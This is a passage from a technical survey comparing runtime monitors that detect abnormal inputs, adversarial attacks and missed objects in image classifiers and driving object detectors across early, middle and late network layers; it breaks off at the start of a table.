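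On digits, the Gaussian monitor detected 44.6 per cent of abnormal images using the first fully connected layer and 73.5 per cent using the last hidden layer. Using all four fully connected layers raised detection to 80.0 per cent, but 9.8 per cent of alarms were then false, compared with 6.4 per cent for the last hidden layer alone. The comparison included no convolutional layers.

The Gaussian monitor no longer uses clusters, so it ignores which activations occur together. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) restore the clusters and fit separate Gaussian intervals to each one. They tested the combined monitor on the last hidden layer, using images that the network misclassified. They set the threshold to accept about 90 per cent of correctly classified normal images. Flagging images at random at the corresponding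 10 per cent rate would give a recall of 10 per cent.

For a CIFAR-10 network, the combined monitor caught 22 per cent of errors on normal images, 20 per cent of objects from CIFAR-100 and 39 per cent of traffic signs. Without clusters, these figures were 5, 3 and 19 per cent. For a traffic-sign network, the combined monitor caught 50 per cent of errors on normal images and 97 per cent of images with altered contrast, but only 39 per cent of blurred images. A Mahalanobis-style score on the same layer of the CIFAR-10 network caught 24 per cent of errors on normal images without clusters, so the added complexity had no clear benefit.

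The monitor that caught 22 per cent of the errors read each unit's sum before the ReLU. The best version that read the units after the ReLU caught under 2 per cent of the same errors. A likely reason is that the ReLU turns all negative sums into zero, which removes the differences between them. Monitoring only the most influential quarter of the units still caught 20 per cent.

### Tuning and comparing monitors with Monitizer

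*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) is a free tool for choosing between these designs. It includes 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 trained networks, and engineers can add their own networks and images. The engineer specifies the kind of abnormal input to detect, such as blurred images, and the minimum share of normal images that the monitor must accept. The tool tries different settings, keeps the best, and reports the results separately for each kind of abnormal input. It can generate noisy, blurred or rotated images, but the engineer has to supply images of new objects.

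In one demonstration, the tool tuned four monitors on a digit network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The Gaussian monitor detected the most photographs, but it also raised false alarms on about 30 per cent of normal digits. The other three raised fewer false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor would detect the most at an equal false-alarm rate.

Azeem and colleagues also compared the AUROCs of all the monitors except the box monitor, which has no single threshold to vary. The network was fully connected, so the comparison provides no evidence about convolutional layers. GradNorm, which uses gradients, had the highest AUROC on noisy digits (0.89) but an AUROC of 0 on digits with inverted colours.

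Some of these scores probably have the wrong sign. Energy and MaxLogit both use the network's outputs before the softmax, so they should rank images similarly. Yet their AUROCs add up to exactly 1 for all five kinds of abnormal input in the main comparison (for example, 0.82 and 0.18 on Japanese characters), as they would if the two rankings were identical but one was reversed. The Gaussian monitor's 0.16 on the same characters may have the same cause, in which case the correct value would be 0.84. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which monitor is best. It does support the broader claim that no monitor works well on everything, because reversing GradNorm's sign would only swap where it succeeds and where it fails.

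### Formal bounds on small changes

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested pattern monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. Small changes in the light during the day could cause false alarms. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent too high for driving, because at ten frames a second it would mean one false alarm every ten seconds.

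The remedy is to allow for small changes when building the monitor. For each training image, Cheng calculates the lowest and highest value each monitored unit could take if every pixel changed by up to a small amount Δ. The calculation passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(2a − b), with a = 3 and b = 4, so its activation is 2. If a and b can each change by 0.1, the activation can range from 2 × 2.9 − 4.1 = 1.7 to 2 × 3.1 − 3.9 = 2.3.

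A box monitor then widens its stored range to include everything from 1.7 to 2.3. An on-off monitor records whether the whole range lies on one side of the unit's cut-off. If the cut-off is 2, the unit could be on or off, so the monitor marks it as "don't care" and accepts both. Cheng also describes a finer version that sorts each activation into one of four ranges, using two bits per unit.

The result is a mathematical guarantee that the monitor won't raise an alarm if every pixel of a new image lies within Δ of the corresponding pixel in some training image. Engineers can apply Δ to the output of a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

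On the race track, the best ordinary monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.62 per cent, and the robust version reduced it to 0.125 per cent. At ten frames a second, this cuts false alarms from about 220 an hour to 45. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed about the same, but gives no figures. Some monitors reached zero false positives and raised few warnings of any kind.

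The guarantee covers only inputs very close to the training images. Moving the camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than a small Δ, so a normal frame can still trigger an alarm. The monitor is also not guaranteed to detect abnormal inputs, and widening the stored ranges can only make it accept more inputs.

The guarantee can help an attacker. An attacker who changes a training image by less than Δ per pixel is certain to avoid an alarm, even if the change makes the network give the wrong answer. FGSM makes small, bounded changes of this kind. A real attack would more often start from a new frame, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but the wider ranges may also help that attack avoid an alarm.

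The calculated ranges also tend to become too wide in deeper layers. The method treats a unit's inputs as if they could vary independently, even when they depend on the same pixels, so it overestimates the unit's range, and the error grows from layer to layer. This may be why some of Cheng's monitors raised so few warnings. The ranges would be tighter in an early layer, but the monitor would have to store many more activations.

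### Binary patterns from convolutional layers

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, made on-off patterns practical for convolutional layers by reducing each filter's grid of activations to its maximum. They then set a cut-off at a chosen percentile of these maxima. With 64 filters and a cut-off at the 75th percentile, the 16 filters with the highest maxima count as on and the rest as off. A cut-off at zero would be less useful, because most filters probably respond somewhere in the image.

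Taking each filter's maximum worked better than average pooling in their tests. It should also help detect small stickers, which barely change a filter's average but can raise its maximum by the full amount they add. However, the pattern changes only if the maximum crosses the cut-off.

To score a new image, the monitor finds the most similar training pattern and counts the units in which the image's pattern differs from it. The monitor stores every training pattern, but the patterns are small. With 512 filters, 50,000 patterns take about 3.2 megabytes, compared with about 100 megabytes for the same number of feature vectors in a nearest-neighbour monitor.

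Olber and colleagues found no layer that was best for every network and dataset. They therefore test each layer on examples of abnormal images, keep the best three to nine layers, and combine their distances or votes. Like Lee and colleagues' detector, their method needs abnormal examples for tuning. Their evaluation was stricter, however, because the abnormal test images came from a different dataset than the tuning images.

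Averaged over 308 combinations of datasets, the monitor's AUROC was 0.914 on a VGG-16 network, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis detector. On a ResNet-50 it was 0.857, about the same as ODIN's 0.856, though the monitor did clearly worse than ODIN when the training set was CIFAR-10. The monitor took 8 milliseconds per image on the VGG-16 and 15 on the ResNet-50, while the Mahalanobis detector took 217 and 86 milliseconds on the same computer.

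### Intel's quantile markers

Most monitors in this section detect unfamiliar images, but hardware faults can also make a network fail. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) built one detector for both input faults (noise, blur and reduced contrast) and memory faults (single flipped bits in the stored weights or activations). Its task was to find faults that silently changed the network's result. They did not test it on deliberate attacks.

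Two kinds of change in a layer's activations can reveal these faults. A flipped bit can make a few activations enormous, which Geissler and colleagues call a peak shift. Noise or blur changes many activations slightly, which they call a bulk shift. Suppose the activations of five filters, each summed over the whole image, are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If noise adds 1 to each, the minimum, median and maximum all rise by 1. If a flipped bit turns the 6 into 6 million, only the maximum changes.

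The monitor sums each filter's activations in this way and then takes every tenth percentile, from 0 to 100, across the filters. These 11 numbers are the layer's quantile markers. The monitor compares each marker with its lowest and highest values on fault-free training images and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, where a value above 0.5 means the marker is outside the normal range. A decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons that a person can follow, then uses these numbers to detect whether there is a fault and classify it.

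The full version for YOLO, an object detector with 75 convolutional layers, uses 825 markers. Geissler and colleagues ranked the markers by importance and found that, across the networks they tested, two to four markers from two or three layers kept at least 95 per cent of the full version's precision and recall.

One marker almost always has to come from the last few layers, because a memory fault does not affect the layers before it. Another should come from the first half of the network, to help the detector recognise input faults and distinguish them from memory faults. Input faults are detectable from the first layer, which is encouraging for early-layer monitoring, at least for noise, blur and contrast.

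Geissler and colleagues summarise performance as up to about 96 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall. The reduced detectors had precision of 92.0 to 96.7 per cent and recall of 95.9 to 99.5 per cent, depending on the network and dataset.

These results come from favourable conditions. The decision tree was trained and tested on the same kinds of fault, so the results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Faulty runs also made up about two thirds of the data. With that mix, 96 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall would mean false alarms on about 8 per cent of fault-free runs. At that rate, if only one frame in 1,000 were faulty, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

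The reduced detectors added between 0.3 and 1.6 per cent to the running time of the study's three object detectors. For image classifiers, they added 10.7 per cent to a ResNet-50 and 53.8 per cent to AlexNet, a small, old network. Geissler and colleagues explain that the classifiers do less computation of their own, so the same monitoring takes up a larger share of the running time.

### Box monitors in 2026

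Plain box monitors are still in use. Dario and colleagues put one on an intermediate layer of a network that finds runways in camera images, to catch inputs the network is likely to get wrong. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to several convolutional layers and the last hidden layer at once.

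For each convolutional filter, their monitor records the share of positions where the value before the ReLU is positive, and the lowest and highest values on the grid. A layer with 64 filters therefore needs 192 ranges per box. The monitor divides the vector of lowest values and the vector of highest values each by its length, much as Müller and Hein do with late features, but leaves the shares unchanged. The shares could therefore preserve some evidence of fog or a dirty lens, if these weaken edges so much that the edges no longer activate their filters.

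Yahiaoui and colleagues also cluster the training images using only the shares, because clustering works poorly with too many variables, and then build each box from all the recorded values.

The monitor replaces the box's yes-or-no result with a score. In its simplest form, the score is the smallest number of ranges that the image violates in any box for the predicted class. If an image lies outside 3 ranges of one such box and 40 of another, its score is 3. Engineers can use clean images to set a threshold on the score and can compare the monitor with others by AUROC. Yahiaoui and colleagues report good separation of normal and abnormal images on classification benchmarks.

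The simple count gives early layers little influence because they usually have fewer filters than later ones. A layer with 64 filters can add at most 192 violations to the score, while one with 512 can add up to 1,536. An engineer who cares most about changes in edges or colours may need to count the early layers separately.

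## Experiments that compare early, middle and late layers

How much an engineer should rely on early layers depends on what their activations reveal. Two plausible accounts of what they reveal predict different results.

On the first account, early layers expose changes in texture and noise before later layers discard them. A classifier learns to give the same answer for a clean photograph of a stop sign and a grainy one, so its later layers must respond to both in much the same way. Suppose four neighbouring units each output 5.0 on a clean patch, and grain changes the outputs to 5.8, 4.1, 5.7 and 4.4. A later unit that averages the four outputs 5.0 for both patches, so a monitor on that unit would miss grain that a monitor on the four earlier units could detect.

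The second account favours later layers because a small adversarial change grows with depth. If each layer multiplied the change by 1.5, it would be about 58 times larger after ten layers, so a monitor near the output would have much more to detect. A monitor on an early layer may also miss new objects made of ordinary textures. A sofa on a motorway has the same kinds of edges, colours and cloth as the cars and clothed pedestrians in the training images, so its activations may look unusual only in a later layer that combines these features into shapes.

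The network computes each layer from the ones before it, so a late layer can't hold information about the image that the early layers lack. The first layer's activations contain information about the sofa too, but a simple score, such as a Mahalanobis distance on pooled activations, can't detect it there. Every experiment that compares layers therefore tests a layer and a score together, and another score might rank the layers differently.

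### How an attack changes with depth

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) showed in theory that a change to the input can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) measured this growth in residual networks and found that changes from FGSM attacks grew faster than random noise of the same size. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply towards the end, where they lined up closely with the direction that the stage's last unit amplifies most. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) similarly found that deviations in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, were generally larger in deeper layers, and larger under attack than under random noise.

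More recent measurements suggest the growth is uneven. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared attacks with harmless transformations across 12 combinations of dataset and network, and found that adversarial changes grow mainly at a few transitions between layers. Its indicator for this pattern was positive for 88 per cent of attacked images and 4 per cent of harmlessly transformed ones. A monitor placed just before the main jump would miss most of the growth, even if it were fairly deep in the network.

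A monitor compares each change in activation with the normal variation at that layer, so the layer where an attack causes the largest change isn't always the best one to monitor. Suppose an attack changes an early activation by 0.02 and a late one by 3. If the standard deviation across normal images is 0.005 in the early layer and 2 in the late one, the early change is 4 standard deviations and the late change is 1.5.

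The direction of the change also matters. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) looked up the nearest neighbours of attacked images at different depths. Fewer of these neighbours belonged to the correct class as depth increased, and in the deep layers the attacked images lay among images of the wrong class. For example, an attacked stop sign could end up among ordinary speed-limit signs. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest class mean might then accept it, even if it had moved far from the other stop signs.

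*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) supports early monitoring. It reports that the feature vectors of attacked and normal images differ substantially at every level. Retraining only the early layers on attacked images made the networks much harder to fool, while retraining only the late layers did not. The paper concludes that attacks create unusual features early on, which then produce unusual patterns in the late layers. This is compatible with the nearest-neighbour results, since an image can be closer to the wrong class than to the right one and still be unusual for both.

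### Choosing the best layer in hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well each layer of a ResNet18 separates normal images from abnormal ones. Their score is called the energy. With its temperature setting at 1, it is

E = −log Σ_i e^(a_i)

where the a_i are the layer's activations. The largest activations dominate the sum. For example, activations of 1, 2 and 5 give an energy of −5.07, and the 5 alone would give −5. Other researchers had already used the energy of a network's final scores as an output monitor. Guglielmo and Masana applied the same formula to every hidden layer.

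For each set of abnormal images, they used the true labels to pick the hidden layer with the highest AUROC. They call this an oracle, because nobody could make that choice before deployment. They also used the labels to decide, for each layer, whether high or low energy counted as abnormal, since some layers gave images from new classes lower energy than normal ones. Both choices overstate what a real monitor would achieve, so the oracle's results are better read as a rough upper limit for this score on a single hidden layer.

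The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Abnormal images | Final scores | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, similar to the training classes | 0.876 | 0.903 |
| New classes, less similar | 0.912 | 0.960 |
| Changed brightness | 0.565 | 0.830 |
| Fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.844 | 0.997 |
| Glass blur | 0.858 | 0.885 |

Across all 19 kinds of image corruption tested, the average AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.94. Early layers did well on these corruptions, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be later in the network. These results fit the first account for covariate shift and the second for new objects.

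Even with the oracle, the best hidden layer sometimes did worse than the final scores. Guglielmo and Masana made 24 comparisons on new classes, using ResNets, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer, and the final scores did better in eight of them. The gap was largest on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where a ResNet18 reached 0.909 on dissimilar classes with its final scores and 0.761 with its best hidden layer. On the transformer, each approach did better in four comparisons.

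Guglielmo and Masana also tried to do without the oracle by collecting the energies of all layers into one list and scoring the list. Their best version, which used nearest neighbours, reached 0.851 on CIFAR-10 for similar new classes and 0.890 for dissimilar ones, both slightly below the final scores. They quote benchmark results for the 2018 multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which reached only 0.604 and 0.739. On the SVHN house numbers, that detector reached 0.774, well below what its recall in the original test implies. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the Gaussian assumption is the cause. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because the original detector had learned its weights from SVHN images.

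### Combining layers

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven large pretrained image networks, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and converts the similarities into confidences.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed the features of each hidden layer through the network's final classification step. They used the highest confidence as that layer's score, as an output monitor does with the last layer. The normal images came from ImageNet, and the abnormal ones from four collections of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Most networks detected abnormal images best at the last layer and poorly at the early ones.

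This design favours the last layer, because training adapted the final step to that layer's features. In several of the networks, early layers gave nearly the same confidence to every class. The experiment shows that this final step extracts little class information from early features. A distance or box monitor checks whether the activations themselves look unusual, which the experiment didn't test.

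Averaging the confidences from a few layers, always including the last, worked better. The researchers chose the layers by running unlabelled normal images through the network and picking the combination whose scores were most concentrated, which requires no abnormal examples. The table shows the percentage of abnormal images that CLIP missed when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of normal ones. The CLIP papers call this a false-positive rate because they treat normal images as the positive class. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are versions of CLIP's image network that divide the image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively.

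| Abnormal images | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, combined | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 30.7 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.4 | 45.6 | 41.0 | 29.0 |
| Scenes (Places) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 35.7 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 25.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| Average | 42.3 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 29.0 |

Detection of textures improved most on ViT-B/16, by about 32 percentage points, though that network did worse on one of the two scene collections. On ViT-B/32, detection of textures and of the plant and animal photographs each improved by about 22 points. Gains were largest with three to six layers, and adding more sometimes hurt performance. Of the seven networks, CLIP benefited most. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to its layers holding different information while still tending to rank the same class as most likely.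 A supervised transformer, whose layers were more redundant, gained almost nothing. The best combination of layers also changed with the normal dataset, so an engineer can't simply copy a list of layers from one application to another.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, used the test labels to find which CLIP layers would have separated each image best. The helpful layers were often early or middle ones in ViT-B/16, especially for textures, but mostly late ones in ViT-B/32. The two networks share a design and a training method, so a rule such as "use early layers for textures" may not carry over even between similar networks.

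They then built Voyager, which chooses layers separately for each image. A small extra network, the router, uses the image's features to select a combination of layers that always includes the last one. It is trained on a few normal images and on web photographs of things outside the normal classes. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Voyager missed 18.9 per cent of abnormal images, compared with about 33.5 per cent for the best fixed combination. Part of this gain comes from the web photographs. When crops of normal images replaced them in training, Voyager missed 26.7 per cent, still fewer than the fixed combination.

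A monitor that always reads the same layer fails partly because different disturbances damage different layers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied new-class images when the same corruption affects both normal and abnormal images, as when fog covers a whole street. On CIFAR-100, defocus blur made the two groups harder to separate in early layers, while Gaussian noise did so in late layers. Blur removes the fine edges that early units respond to, so the early layers retain little that distinguishes familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

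The monitor DART keeps two running averages at each of several layers, one for images it currently classifies as normal and one for those it classifies as new. At each layer, it scores an image by the image's relative distance to the two averages, then takes the mean of these scores over the layers. Single-layer versions sometimes beat the full version, but each failed badly under some corruptions.

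The same study shows that corruption can defeat a monitor fitted to clean images. On ImageNet, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.87 on clean images to 0.36 under strong corruption, and a single-layer version fell from 0.81 to 0.26. Values below 0.5 mean that the detector usually rated corrupted images from new classes as more normal than corrupted images from known classes. DART reached 0.89 under corruption, but the main tests suited it unusually well because half the images in every batch were abnormal. According to the paper, DART can still work when only 1 per cent are abnormal, if its averages stabilise early on.

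### The Karlsruhe traffic-sign experiment

None of these comparisons involves deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests monitors on attacked traffic signs. It uses six image classifiers and four datasets: LISA from the United States, GTSRB from Germany, DFG from Slovenia, and Synset, which is computer-generated.

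The monitor is a normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps that learns to turn normal images into numbers following a standard bell curve. For an input x and a flow g, the log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det(∂g/∂x)|

where p_Z is the bell curve's density, and the last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the data around x. The monitor raises an alarm when −log p(x) is too high. Suppose x is a single number and the flow computes g(x) = (x − 5)/2. An input of 5 maps to the centre of the bell curve and scores 1.6. An input of 9 lands two standard deviations away and scores 3.6.

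Gasimov trained some flows on the image's three colour channels alone. He trained others on the image stacked with the classifier's activations from one layer, enlarged to the size of the image. All the flows were trained only on clean signs, so the monitor, unlike the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, needs no attacked examples for training.

The attacks were FGSM and two methods that repeat its step many times, PGD and APGD. APGD, which adjusts its own step size, usually caused the most misclassifications. For example, it reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on LISA from 99.9 to 0.7 per cent.

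Gasimov gave the flow the image plus activations from the first, middle or last block of convolutional layers. He reports that detection got worse from the first block to the last on all six networks and all four datasets. His explanation, which resembles the nearest-neighbour findings, is that early activations still contain the noise, but after a successful attack the late activations look like those of an ordinary sign from the wrong class. This makes the flow more likely to accept the image.

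The experiment can't separate this explanation from a simpler one, which is that late layers have many more channels. Extra channels make a flow harder to train and make the image a smaller share of its input. A ResNet18's first layer adds 64 channels to the image's three, while its last layers add 512. If the most useful evidence is in the pixels, hundreds of other channels could hide it, even if those channels don't resemble the wrong class. A fairer test would reduce each layer to the same number of channels.

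Gasimov's detailed tables compare the image alone with the image plus first-layer activations. For ResNet18 under APGD, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Image alone | Image plus first layer |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0.9834 | 0.9968 |
| GTSRB | 0.9888 | 0.9860 |
| DFG | 0.8005 | 0.9786 |
| Synset | 0.9870 | 0.9811 |

Adding the first layer's activations to the image helped on two of the four datasets, and helped a great deal on DFG. Over all networks and attacks, it gave a higher AUROC than the image alone in 39 of 72 comparisons: 15 of 18 on LISA, none on GTSRB, 15 of 18 on DFG and 9 of 18 on Synset. These results don't fit the thesis's conclusion that the image alone is consistently better. Against APGD, the image alone exceeded 0.98 in only 6 of 24 cases, although the thesis says it routinely does so.

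The activations helped most where the image alone did worst. On DFG under APGD, they raised the average AUROC over the six networks from 0.85 to 0.92. On GTSRB, the image alone reached at least 0.97 in every test, which left little room for improvement. In six tests on LISA and DFG, adding the activations did worse than using the image alone, and all six involved the same network, CNN-STN. It adds 100 channels at its first layer, compared with 24 to 64 for the others, which is consistent with extra channels diluting the score.

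All the information in the first layer is already in the image, so the layer's benefit must come from presenting that information in a more useful form. A flow that receives edge and colour responses doesn't have to learn them from pixels. The experiment didn't include the first layer without the image, so it doesn't show how well an early-layer monitor would work on its own.

Adding the activations makes the monitor much slower. On LISA, a ResNet18 took 0.62 milliseconds per image without a monitor, 0.92 with the image-only flow and 10.98 with the first layer added. A camera at 60 frames a second leaves 16.7 milliseconds per frame, so the larger flow would fit on the same hardware, although Gasimov considers it unusable in real time. The experiments ran on powerful graphics processors, and a car's computer may well be slower.

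The attacks were also unusually strong, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels, whereas many studies allow 8 or fewer. Changes this large should be easier to detect in pixels and early activations, so the results may not carry over to subtler attacks. The attacker knew the classifier but not the monitor, so the thesis did not test adaptive attacks.

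### Compression mistaken for an attack

A monitor that responds to fine texture may also raise alarms on harmless changes to it, such as JPEG compression, which stores fine detail less precisely. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tested whether a monitor can distinguish compression from an attack. They generated 1,002 fake portraits and changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 levels so that deepfake detectors would classify the portraits as real photographs.

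Their first monitor used only the outputs of eight deepfake detectors. It recorded how these outputs changed when the image was cropped, and learned to recognise attacks from the changes. In a small trial, it reached an AUROC of 0.981. Among a competition's test images, it flagged 87 per cent of the most heavily compressed real images and 7 per cent of the most lightly compressed ones.

Kim and colleagues then measured Mahalanobis distances in the last hidden layer of two detectors. Real photographs compressed at JPEG quality 80 usually lay farther from normal than attacked portraits did, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The AUROC for distinguishing attacked portraits from the compressed photographs was 0.18 for one detector and 0.07 for the other. Any threshold low enough to catch most attacks would therefore also flag nearly all the compressed photographs.

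They then measured distances at five depths of DINOv2, an image transformer, using 100 images of each kind. The table gives each layer's AUROC for separating attacked portraits from the two comparison groups.

| Layer | Against unattacked fake portraits | Against compressed real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.463 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| 19 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 23 | 0.923 | 0.981 |

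Layer 4, the earliest, separated attacked portraits perfectly from unattacked ones but could not distinguish the attacked portraits from compressed photographs. The later layers alternated between success and failure, which neither account of depth predicts. The comparison with compressed photographs is also unfair, because all the attacked images were generated faces and all the compressed ones were real, so a layer could separate the two groups by that difference alone. Comparing attacked and compressed versions of the same portraits would remove the problem.

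A logistic regression on all five distances separated every group perfectly in this trial. Kim and colleagues then refitted the class means and covariances on a much larger collection that included the competition's 24,404 test images. The average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, and the monitor caught none of the 1,002 attacked portraits. Five attempted fixes, including rescaling the features, raised recall to at most 4.4 per cent.

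Kim and colleagues blame the broader covariance of the larger collection, but a broader covariance should make distances smaller, since the formula divides by the spread. The cause may instead be the small size of the earlier trial. With only 100 images of each kind, the covariance estimate adds extra variation in directions with little data, which shortens the distances. With thousands of images it adds less, so the distances grow and the old decision rule no longer applies.

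An engineer can reduce this risk by fitting the monitor on many normal frames at the compression levels the camera produces, and by setting the threshold on separate frames of the same kind. But a monitor that accepts more compression as normal may miss some attacks it would otherwise catch.

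## Monitoring object detectors in driving

An image classifier returns a label for every image, but an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the list has no box for that person and so no confidence to check. The car's planning software receives a list that looks as plausible as a correct one. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider missed objects the detection failures most likely to end in catastrophe.

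Detectors discard candidate boxes below a confidence threshold, so an engineer might try lowering it to miss fewer objects. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) tested this in *Did You Miss the Sign?* with a traffic-sign detector on Belgian camera images. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25 per cent of signs in normal weather, 50 per cent in simulated rain and 60 per cent in simulated fog. Getting the miss rate back to 25 per cent in rain or fog would have required accepting every candidate box, including all the wrong ones.

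### Monitors fitted to normal frames

A monitor can check whether the whole frame looks normal without using the detector's bounding boxes. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues, 2022) does this for PolyYolo, a camera-based detector trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. It adapts the Gaussian interval monitor, originally made for classifiers, and applies it to the last two hidden layers, so the results provide no evidence about early layers.

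The classifier version keeps separate intervals for each class. That makes little sense for a street scene, which contains many classes at once. A pedestrian affects only a small share of the units, and which units depends on where the pedestrian stands. Hashemi and colleagues therefore fit one interval per unit, using 500 normal images. The monitor scores each new frame by the share of units outside their intervals. The researchers set the threshold on 100 other normal images for a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

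The table shows how many images out of 100 raised an alarm. KITTI and A2D2 are driving datasets recorded with other cars and cameras. The noisy and attacked images are altered Cityscapes images.

| Images | Second-to-last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Cityscapes | 6 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 9 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 92 | 91 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
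| FGSM attack, strength 0.02 | 61 | 65 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.04 | 89 | 92 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

The weakest noise is worrying because it already made PolyYolo miss many objects, though not the large ones, and the monitor flagged hardly more of these images than normal ones. The monitor flagged every KITTI image, although KITTI also shows a German city from a moving car. Those alarms are correct if the aim is to detect OOD inputs, but they don't show that the detector missed anything. The monitor also flagged 3 of 100 normal images, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 to 9 per cent.

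More recent OOD methods for detectors mostly score individual boxes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) proposes PLUM, which averages the features inside each box and computes their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It then ranks this distance only among normal boxes of similar size, and compares boxes cut off by the image border only with others at the border. In the paper's example, a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, and PLUM gives the box a rank of 0.002, near the bottom of the normal boxes.

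PLUM uses the last stage of the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features before other parts draw the boxes. Lee, Park and Kang argue against using early layers because they describe local patterns instead of objects. PLUM reached AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.975 on two sets of abnormal images, with BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, as the normal data.

Those figures cover only objects that got a box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) examined the benchmark that PLUM also uses and found that a common detector drew no box in up to 59 per cent of the images in one test set. Box scores can't detect an object that the detector missed, and the benchmark doesn't penalise them for it.

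### Monitors trained on missed objects

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a frame that looks normal, so several research groups train monitors on the detector's own mistakes. They run the trained detector on frames in which people have marked every relevant object, and label a frame "error" if any marked object has no matching box. They train a second network to predict this label from the detector's activations. Unlike the Audi monitor, which needs only normal images, this approach needs annotated frames and enough misses to learn from. The monitor may also fail to recognise misses whose causes were rare in its training data.

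Rahman and colleagues built an early monitor for traffic sign detectors. They noticed that a missed sign usually still produces strong activations at its location. Their monitor finds such regions where the detector drew no box, takes each channel's maximum there from 33 convolutional outputs throughout the backbone, and uses these values to classify whether the region is a missed sign. At 80 per cent recall on the Belgian images, about 90 per cent of its alarms were correct, falling to 77 per cent in simulated fog. It did as well in normal weather on German images, which it had not trained on. But these figures are for regions instead of frames, and recall excludes missed signs that produce no strong activations.

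Hakan Yekta Yatbaz and colleagues, then at the University of Warwick, turned this into a check on whole frames. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* describes their 2023 camera monitor, which used last-layer activations to predict a drop in mean average precision, a standard overall score for detectors. Processing the activations before training reduced the share of missed errors by 14 per cent on the Berkeley driving images.

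However, a frame can score well on mean average precision even when the detector makes a dangerous miss. For example, the detector may find the only pedestrian and most of the cars but miss the car directly ahead. In 2024, the team switched to labelling a frame as an error whenever the detector missed any object.

In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) also switched from cameras to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Most of the space around a car produces no points, and they found that far fewer than 1 per cent of the last layer's activations were non-zero. They suspected that earlier layers, which have finer grids, would reveal more about missed objects.

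To test this, they trained the same monitoring network on activations from different depths. They used the PointPillars detector on KITTI and the CenterPoint detector on NuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The earliest activations came from the encoder, which turns the point cloud into an image-like grid before the backbone processes it. The table gives the AUROC for separating frames with a missed object from frames without one, and the monitor's running time on a desktop processor.

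| Activations used | KITTI | NuScenes | Time per frame (ms) |
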